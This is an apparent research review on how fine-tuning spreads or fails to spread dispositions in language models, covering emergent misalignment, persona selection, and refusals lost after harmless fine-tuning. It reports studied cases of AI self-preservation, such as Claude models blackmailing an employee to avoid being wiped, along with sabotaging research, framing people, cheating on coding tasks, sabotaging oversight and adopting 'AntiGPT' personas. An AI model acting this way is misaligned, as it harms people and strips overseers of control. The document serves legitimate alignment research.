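Demonstrations carry a lot of information about whoever wrote them. Wang and colleagues generated wrong answers with a model instructed to be wrong, so SFT could have copied that model's attitude along with its mistakes. To test whether the effect depends on this copying, they used reward training, where the learner gets only a score.

The experiments used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and a version of it trained without safety data. One grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law and cars, while a second rewarded accurate answers. Models rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the published scores come from the last checkpoint before incoherent answers passed a set limit.

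The models' written reasoning hints at what changed. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. After training that rewarded bad answers, the reasoning sometimes mentioned a different identity, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". No demonstration had supplied these names during this training.

So emergent misalignment can arise from reinforcement as well as imitation. This fits blind selection, since a grader that approves a harmful answer about brakes also reinforces any general inclination to give harmful answers.

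Training with rewards made the model without safety training much more misaligned than the safety-trained one, whereas SFT made the two about equally misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when training is on-policy. That makes sense, because a safety-trained model produces fewer malicious answers for a bad grader to reward.

Their graders were built to encourage bad answers, which a sensible developer would not do on purpose. In a more realistic test, they trained models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models scored 0% on the 44 questions but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. Learning to cheat can evidently lead to some other kinds of misconduct without making a model malicious in general.

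### Selecting a character

One explanation for these results is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects one. To predict the next line of a novel or an argument on a web forum, a model has to anticipate what a particular kind of person would write. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training refines one such character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users. They don't claim the idea as their own, and several writers had been discussing it since 2022.

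On this view, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. The example should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a security class is probably just helpful.

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful are 1 to 999. A malicious programmer answers an ordinary request with insecure code half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05, or 10, so after three of them the odds are about even. But if the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it 90% of the time, so the odds stay at 1 to 999 however many examples the model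 sees.

If these two characters were the only possibilities, thousands of independent examples would make the malicious one nearly certain, but the fine-tuned models still gave many ordinary answers. Carelessness or a narrow quirk about code would explain the code as well as malice does. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating, and conclude that it's somewhat too strong for the evidence.

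The same reasoning covers harmless cases. One model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German," but gave it no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, so statements about the character had changed its behavior much as examples would.

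Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. Of the 2.1 million features it produced, they picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then turned each one up or down to find out which affected behavior.

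The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It became more active with as little as 5% bad data, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions.

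Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm or satire, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtle errors. Some of these models may have been closer to a comedian giving terrible advice than to a criminal. These would be different dispositions, although "misaligned" describes both.

This is good evidence that something from pretraining plays a causal role. It doesn't rule out other causes, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text mostly finds features of pretraining text. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about the whole field, comparing it to searching under a streetlight.

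### Teaching a model why

Bad dispositions can spread unintentionally, as in emergent misalignment, but good ones often fail to spread when developers want them to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared several ways to make good dispositions spread.

The test cases were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the agent reads in company email that an employee named Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed him. In the other two, the agent could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

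To reduce misbehavior, Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test. They sampled responses, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and used them for SFT. Misbehavior fell only to 15%.

They then changed the responses but kept the same kind of dilemma. While sampling, they added an instruction telling the model, for example, to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, and they removed it before training. The assistant in these responses made the same choice but spent more effort discussing its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

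In the last SFT dataset, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas. The assistant faced none itself and only talked. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act without human approval more often, because attacks have become too fast for the analysts. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to undo.

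| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Average misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the final result as zero, but the later comparisons imply about 1%. Either way, training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. In the blackmail scenario, a model without the advice training called the threat an ethical gray area and went ahead. After the training, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

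The advice format did little by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, misbehavior was 19%, barely better than with no training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misbehavior only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

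Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results support this, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding reasons from the effects of other improvements a rewrite may make, such as making the answer more candid or more careful.

The weak result with bare actions also has a simpler explanation. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most runs, and filtered responses stay close to what a model would have done anyway, which makes them less useful for changing a disposition.

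All these percentages come from the three tests, and models trained on different datasets can score the same on those tests but behave differently elsewhere. So Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior on the audit, even though the larger set of dilemmas had reduced it to about 1% on the tests. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

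The larger set of dilemmas contained plenty of ethical reasoning, so reasoning alone did not make good behavior generalize. The variety of situations probably matters too. If every example involves an AI under threat with a tempting way to escape, a model can lower its loss by learning only what to do and say in that situation.

### Documents and stories

Another set of experiments began with documents instead of demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on text that other models had written about Claude's constitution, then gave it general SFT on chat. Some of the documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and others were fictional stories about an AI that behaves well.

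With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and the models had much less other training. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many narrated what the character thought and felt during ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this narration was necessary or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked.

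They also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same information. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better than the chats did, but the difference was small on open-ended questions about values. Combining constitution documents with good chat demonstrations improved every measure on a lighter version of the audit.

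Training on documents like these changes what the assistant does, even though they contain no responses in the assistant's role for training to strengthen. An account of fine-tuning based only on strengthening responses cannot explain this. The character view predicts it, since people learn about a character from descriptions as well as from dialogue.

### The same demonstrations, different values

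*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how such documents affect what a model learns from demonstrations. A model spec is a developer's statement of how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents about the spec.

Li and colleagues first used a deliberately silly example, in which the demonstrations expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with those tastes might like cheap and accessible things, or American things, or just those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one that explained the tastes by affordability and one by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese demonstrations.

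The copies ended up with different values. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had some effect without the cheese data, but less than the documents and cheese data combined.

The demonstrations strengthened identical responses to identical prompts, so they can't explain the difference between the copies. The copies already differed when the demonstrations began. Similarly, Cook and Mineka's monkeys saw the same display of fear, whether it was directed at snakes or flowers, but learned to fear only snakes. However, the documents had stated the link between cheese and values, so the experiment shows that a model can use an explanation it already has, but not that it would have connected cheese preferences to affordability without being told.

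Li and colleagues then tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with no tools and no threat. The table gives the percentage of misaligned behavior.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
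|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

The advantage of documents can shrink with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, and when enough of these included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents. Documents may therefore be a more efficient way to get a result that very many demonstrations with reasoning can also produce, at least on tests this easy.

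They also compared three specs. One stated five rules, a second also explained the values behind each rule, and a third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Models sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time when trained on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations helped most, but subrules also helped, as one would expect if part of the problem was that five rules left too many cases open.

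### Characters and narrow habits

Good demonstrations often spread less readily than bad ones, which suggests that fine-tuning does not always select a character. Lindsey (2026), one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

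The alternative is that SFT teaches habits, each attached to the kind of prompt that appeared in training. This predicts that good behavior will fade as prompts become less familiar, and that irrelevant features of a prompt will matter. Both happened with Claude. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools, and the models' good conduct carried over poorly to tasks with tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool definitions to the prompts used in reward training, along with more varied instructions. No request needed the tools, but behavior on the dilemmas improved somewhat faster. An honest character should not depend on whether a prompt lists unused tools, though a habit learned from one kind of prompt could.

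Some habits seem too mechanical to belong to any character. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", worked out that it is, replied "No", and then apologized. They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They still think the character view can accommodate it, since an actor given contradictory directions might play a part badly. That may be right, but the view becomes hard to refute if every odd result can be explained as poor acting.

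Neither view fully explains Anthropic's comparison. Training on 10,000 good actions in dilemmas like the tests hardly helped, though it should have nearly solved the tests if SFT taught narrow habits. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations improved conduct on the tests but not on the audit, where it should also have helped if SFT selected characters. A demonstration may generalize only as far as the best explanation for it applies. Restraint in one sort of dilemma could come from good values, caution, or recognizing a familiar kind of test, but thoughtful advice on many subjects is harder to explain without something like good values.

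A model can also learn both a broad disposition and a specific habit. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and gave it a little more SFT, on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 small updates, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with the code and 0.5% with the health advice. Training on health advice thus nearly eliminated misalignment that came from programming, as the character view predicts. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so part of the specific habit remained.

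Good dispositions can spread if someone selects for that spread. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to mitigate ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents found these methods by optimizing several safety benchmarks at once, and each problem already had a good public measure. Lindsey's observation concerns character in general, for which no such measure exists.

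The habit view is the closest to operant conditioning. On this view, training strengthens a particular response to a particular cue, and older behavior should prevail wherever the cue is missing. SFT still differs from operant conditioning because the model doesn't produce its own response during training or receive a consequence for it.

In the character view, training strengthens characters rather than individual responses. The model doesn't have to produce a response and receive a consequence for it, since training on an essay about a character can have some of the same effect as a reward. Selection is still blind, because training favors whichever character best accounts for the data, including one the developer never had in mind. Characters also compete with each other, as responses do in the operant view. In one of Anthropic's dilemmas, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the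 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. If fine-tuning works as operant reinforcement, these are equally good habits, because both keep the instructions confidential. Marks and colleagues instead predict that training on the first answer, which is a lie, would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

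## Whether fine-tuned dispositions drift back toward pretraining

A developer who has instilled a good disposition also needs it to last. Good behavior at the end of training doesn't guarantee that it will, since the Brelands' pigs also performed well at first and later relapsed. Whether a fine-tuned model could relapse in the same way depends partly on why the pigs did.

### Explanations of instinctive drift

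Breland and Breland attributed the drift to instinct, which accounts for the behavior the animals drifted toward but not for why the drift began. Pavlovian conditioning is one possible explanation. A pig that gets food for delivering coins learns that coins signal food, so it starts rooting the coins as it would root food. Every reward strengthens this association along with the trick, which would explain why the rooting grew with practice and why hungrier pigs rooted more.

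Experiments with pigeons show how strong such signals can be. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a key for a few seconds before giving hungry pigeons food. The food came whatever the birds did, but they usually started pecking the key after fewer than a hundred pairings. A year later, Williams and Williams made a peck turn off the light and cancel that delivery of food, but the birds kept pecking.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, connect these results with the Brelands' animals. In their own experiment, four pigeons received food every 12 seconds regardless of what they did. All four came to peck at the wall around the feeder in the seconds before the food arrived, and the overall pattern changed little when the birds had to peck a key to get the food. Staddon and Simmelhag argue that the law of effect can't explain the Brelands' cases, because the misbehavior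 delayed the reward. They consider the Pavlovian description better, but not completely satisfactory.

The Pavlovian account implies that the kind of reward should matter, because animals handle food differently from water. In 1978, Boakes and colleagues trained rats to deliver ball bearings in exchange for food or water. *A study of misbehavior*, Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the experiment, reports that the rats took longer to deliver the bearings when the reward was food. That fits the idea that animals tend to hold and chew a token they exchange for food.

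However, animals don't simply treat the signal as food. *William Timberlake* (Arnet, 2019) describes a 1975 experiment in which Timberlake and Grant used a live rat on a platform as the signal. The other rats explored and sniffed it, as rats do when they feed together. If the signal had become a substitute for food, they should have gnawed it.

Timberlake concluded that the reward activates a whole system of feeding behavior, and that the signal determines which parts of the system appear. In a later experiment where a rolling ball bearing signaled food, rats chased the bearing like prey, then handled and chewed it when they caught it. This behavior-systems account also explains why the Brelands' chickens had trouble mainly with capsules that rolled. Other chickens, which had learned to swing a toy baseball bat for food, chased the ball all over the field once the Brelands removed the cage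 that had kept them from it.

### What the two accounts require of a model

Pavlovian drift requires a reward that produces an unlearned response, a signal that comes before the reward, and enough pairings for the animal to connect the two. The animal's response to the signal must also interfere with the trained trick. SFT has no reward, so it does not meet the first requirement.

The comparison with animals fails for reward training too, because the model never encounters its score as an animal encounters food. Software multiplies a gradient by the score, and nothing in this process makes the model act in anticipation of it. Some forms of reward training include a second network that predicts the score from the text so far, which resembles a learned expectation of food. But that network generates none of the text, and its predictions only adjust the size of the updates.

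The behavior-systems account requires an organized repertoire and cues that bring out parts of it. A pretrained model arguably has both, since it can write in the voice of many characters and the prompt influences which one it uses. Kutasov and colleagues explain Claude's blackmail in this way. They think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and, because its safety training had not covered such situations, fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction.

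The cue in that explanation works somewhat like Timberlake's rolling bearing, but the rest of the process differs. In the rat, food activates the feeding system, and the misbehavior develops over repeated rewards. Claude could blackmail someone the first time it saw the prompt, so it had not learned good conduct in that situation and then lost it through practice.

Neither SFT nor reward training supplies the reward that drives drift in animals, and both leave behaviors learned in pretraining in place. If these explanations are right, the risk of the kind of drift the Brelands described is low with either method, so choosing SFT over reward training changes it little.

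### What "drift" can mean for a model

People use the word for at least three changes in a model:

- **Change during continued reward training.** The developer keeps rewarding the same behavior, and the model's conduct gradually changes. This is the closest match to the pigs, which got worse while the Brelands were still paying them for coins.
- **Reversion after further fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model on something else, such as medical questions, and an earlier disposition weakens. The closest animal case is a dog that forgets one trick while learning another, which isn't what the Brelands described.
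- **Change within a long conversation.** The weights stay fixed, and the model's own earlier mistakes or the loss of its original instructions affect what it writes next.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model might stay honest through months of reward training but lose that honesty after a customer fine-tunes it for an afternoon.

### Continued training

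Reward training is unlikely to produce the kind of decline seen in the pigs, whose earnings kept falling. On average, a policy-gradient step moves the weights in the direction that increases expected reward, so a sufficiently small step should not lower it. If a model's score fell steadily under the same grader, the cause would probably be noisy or oversized updates. A more familiar problem is that the score keeps rising because the model has learned to give answers that score well but aren't good. This is also drift, but there's no reason to expect it to lead back toward pretraining.

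The KL penalty does pull a model back toward an earlier version of itself. If r is the reward for a response y, π₀ is the model at the start of reward training, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the wanted response starts at a probability of 0.01 and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn nothing. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives it a probability of 99.6%. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 6.9%, so the model mostly keeps its older behavior. The developer sets this balance in advance, and it doesn't shift toward the old behavior with practice. The starting point π₀ has also usually been through SFT, so the pull is toward that fine-tuned model rather than the pretrained one.

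Continued SFT on the same demonstrations leaves even less room for decline, because each update raises the probability of the demonstrated answer. A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers is a more interesting case, since the pigs drifted while practicing. If the model samples an answer and takes an SFT step on it, the average step is

Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

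Training a model only on its own samples should neither strengthen nor weaken a disposition, apart from noise from the limited sample. The probabilities of its possible answers always add up to 1, so the pushes toward different answers cancel on average.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief, then trained a series of models, each on text its predecessor had generated. With SFT, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. With DPO, a trait could reliably grow if one model kept training to prefer its own outputs, but not if each cycle started from a fresh model. The fading could be a return to older behavior or just a loss of detail from repeated copying.

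Kutasov and colleagues tested whether gains from supervised training persist through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, then given either the same general SFT, SFT on high-quality harmless conduct, or SFT on answers about the model's values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning and tested them along the way on the dilemmas, questions about the constitution, and a light version of the automated audit.

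The gains from the documents and the better demonstrations persisted through reward training, and conduct continued to improve. This is good evidence that reward training does not automatically erase what a model learned by imitation. But the rewards in this experiment were for harmlessness, so they reinforced the earlier training, and the gains could be expected to last. A harder test would be to reward a model only for finished code and see whether it stays honest. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

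### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that models return to their pretrained behavior. They call language models "elastic", meaning that a model resists moving away from that behavior and springs back when further training disturbs it.

Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset representing pretraining and a much smaller one representing alignment, then disturbed by a very small third dataset. As the third dataset grows, the model fits the first two less well, and its fit to the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches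 the weaker spring further.

The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show the model its pretraining text again. A few thousand demonstrations can turn a base model into an assistant, so recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect elasticity, but experiments are needed to show whether it exists.

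To test resistance, Ji and colleagues ran SFT on three Llama base models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text from later ones, and later checkpoints on text from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on one dataset, and sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on another. But the two directions used different texts, so the lower loss may partly reflect text that is easier for any model to predict.

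The rebound experiments are more relevant to drift. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples started best, but they declined fastest and ended up worse than the models trained on fewer. After the initial drop, the decline slowed and leveled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions pretrained on more tokens, over a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion.

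Part of this pattern follows from the SFT loss alone, which pushes the model hardest toward targets it considers unlikely. A very safe model should therefore change quickly at first and more slowly later, whatever its pretraining was like. This can explain why the safest models lost their lead, but not why they became less safe than the others. That reversal is the paper's best evidence for a spring-like pull back toward pretraining.

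The second round of training also pushed the models directly toward bad behavior. A model trained on negative reviews learns to write them, so we can't tell whether it is also returning to an earlier state. Harmless training data gives a better test because it doesn't teach the bad behavior directly.

### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and also made versions with extra SFT on 256 or about 10,000 refusals, which lowered the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 6–7% to zero. They then trained all the weights of each model on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public instruction datasets. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers afterward.

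| Model and harmless data | No extra refusals | 256 extra refusals | 10,000 extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

In every row, the models with 256 extra refusals did worse than those with none, even though they had started out safer. That resembles the overtaking that Ji and colleagues found. But the models with 10,000 refusals always did better than those with 256, and in three of the four rows they also did better than those with none, which we would not expect if the models behaved like a simple spring.

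Other abilities declined much less. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0, and Qwen's from 74.3 to 69.7. Refusal was easy to restore. After the 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. In the Llama model trained with 10,000 extra refusals, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any new training.

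The models evidently retained the ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues read off Llama's likely output at each layer and found that its tendency to refuse still rose through the layers, but its tendency to comply rose earlier and further. When they replaced the final layer's activity at the start of the answer with that of the safe version, they recovered 97% of the original preference for refusing.

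A small calculation shows how this can happen so fast. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 and otherwise complies, so the log-odds of refusing are about 4.6. If training on harmless requests makes the model more likely to answer any request and lowers those log-odds by 5, it refuses only 40% of the time, even if it has lost no knowledge of what is harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a larger scale, with 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models. In 84 of the fine-tunes, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers trained a probe on each original model, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a request is harmful, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned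 versions.

At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. But at the last token before the answer, the models that had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were.

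The kind of harmless data also mattered. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tunes of the seven main models, whereas training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left it unchanged. For example, Llama still refused to help rob a bank after training on mathematics, but after the same amount of training on Alpaca it gave a numbered plan that began with research on the bank's security.

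### Whether the lost refusals are a return to pretraining

That numbered plan looks more like an Alpaca answer than a reversion to the base model, which has no particular tendency to answer questions. Nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so the model may have learned to comply more readily. To show drift toward pretraining, we therefore need evidence that the model has moved closer to the base model, not just that it refuses less.

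Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured this. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, choosing either those with the largest gradients, a random selection, or those with middling gradients. A large gradient means the example calls for a large change in the model. They measured the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from the pretrained model and from the aligned model it started from. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, which was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama before fine-tuning.

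| Model and examples | KL from pretrained | KL from aligned | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

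The less safe models were closer to the pretrained model and further from the aligned model, as the elastic account predicts. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients of individual examples pointed toward the pretrained weights. Larger gradients pointed that way slightly more, but the correlations were modest, from 0.18 to 0.41, and appeared only in the final layers.

The KL figures may reflect a change in style rather than a pull back toward pretraining. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, where an aligned model would normally write much more. People wrote Dolly's answers, and people also wrote most pretraining text. Training on terse human answers may therefore make a model's style more like that of its pretrained version. The loss of safety would then accompany the change in style without being caused by a return to pretrained behavior.

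Later training can also remove dispositions that developers didn't want. A little SFT on correct health advice turned Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o back into a helpful assistant, a character that itself comes in large part from fine-tuning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless SFT can erase a behavior trained by earlier SFT. Recently acquired dispositions seem fragile, whether good or bad.

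### Does the training route affect how long a disposition lasts?

Most of this evidence concerns dispositions trained with SFT, either alone or with preference optimization. Ji and colleagues aligned their models with SFT alone, and Guo and colleagues did not test models trained with standard RLHF. So the losses could be a weakness of imitation or could happen to any fine-tuned disposition.

In a fair comparison, a developer would teach the same disposition to two copies of one model, one through demonstrations and the other through rewards, until both did equally well on the same tests. The developer would then give both copies identical further training and see which kept the disposition longer.

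*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tests whether dispositions trained by reward persist. Researchers used reinforcement learning to strengthen beneficial traits in a model, then fine-tuned both that model and the version from before the reinforcement learning on harmful medical data. On average, the reward-trained model's score fell by 0.07 less than the earlier version's on two health tests and by 0.26 less on three broader tests of alignment. Rewards thus made good conduct last longer, especially outside medicine. But the comparison model had less training of this kind overall, so demonstrations of the same traits might have helped just as much. The paper also raises the possibility that large amounts of reinforcement learning entrench such behavior in general.

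Research on forgetting doesn't show whether dispositions last longer after SFT or after reward training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites several studies in which reward training preserved pretrained abilities better than SFT, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. If old and new behavior compete, a method that better preserves the old behavior might also make the new behavior more likely to fade. But a method that changes the model less may also produce a disposition that fits better with the model's other behavior, which could make it harder to dislodge.

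### Three positions on the drift worry

SFT has no reward to bring out older behavior, as food did in the pigs, and the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found is consistent with this. But nothing plays the part of food in reward training either, so its absence is no special reason to trust imitation. It also addresses only the kind of drift seen in the pigs. Training on a hundred harmless examples can undo refusals that a model learned by imitation, which is a problem for developers even though the cause is different.

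The opposite view is that fine-tuned dispositions may still drift back, because the pretrained repertoire remains however the new behavior was trained. The evidence on refusals supports part of this. Fine-tuning often leaves older tendencies in place and changes which of them prevails at the start of an answer, so a small further change can reverse the outcome. But every fine-tuned model retains the older repertoire, and Cao and colleagues found that only some kinds of harmless training weakened refusal. We therefore can't tell when older tendencies will prevail just from their presence. A small change can also strengthen the fine-tuned behavior, since refusal was easy to restore.

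A third option is to drop the animal comparison and describe these changes by how far a model is from its pretrained and aligned versions. Developers can measure that distance with KL divergence, and they can compare SFT and reward training on the same scale without deciding whether either counts as conditioning. Bach and colleagues applied this idea when they trained a small Qwen model on four tasks in a row. Leaving out the large-gradient examples reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 16.6% to 6.0%.

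Distance alone is too crude a measure, though. In the models that had weakened, Cao and colleagues found that the internal activity at the end of a harmful request had moved by about half the original gap between harmful and harmless requests, and in one case by one and a half times the gap. The probe could still tell the two apart because the movement was mostly in directions that didn't affect its output. The change that mattered was in one particular direction, just before the answer began. An account based on distance therefore has to specify which behavior is moving, on which prompts, and toward what.

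With that addition, the third position fits the evidence on further fine-tuning best, but that evidence doesn't yet rule out a pull toward pretraining. Researchers could test for this pull by giving a model two new dispositions that move it equally far from where it started, one toward its pretrained behavior and one away from it, and then fine-tuning it on unrelated data. The disposition that goes against pretraining should fade much faster if the pull exists, while both should fade at about the same rate if new dispositions are simply fragile.
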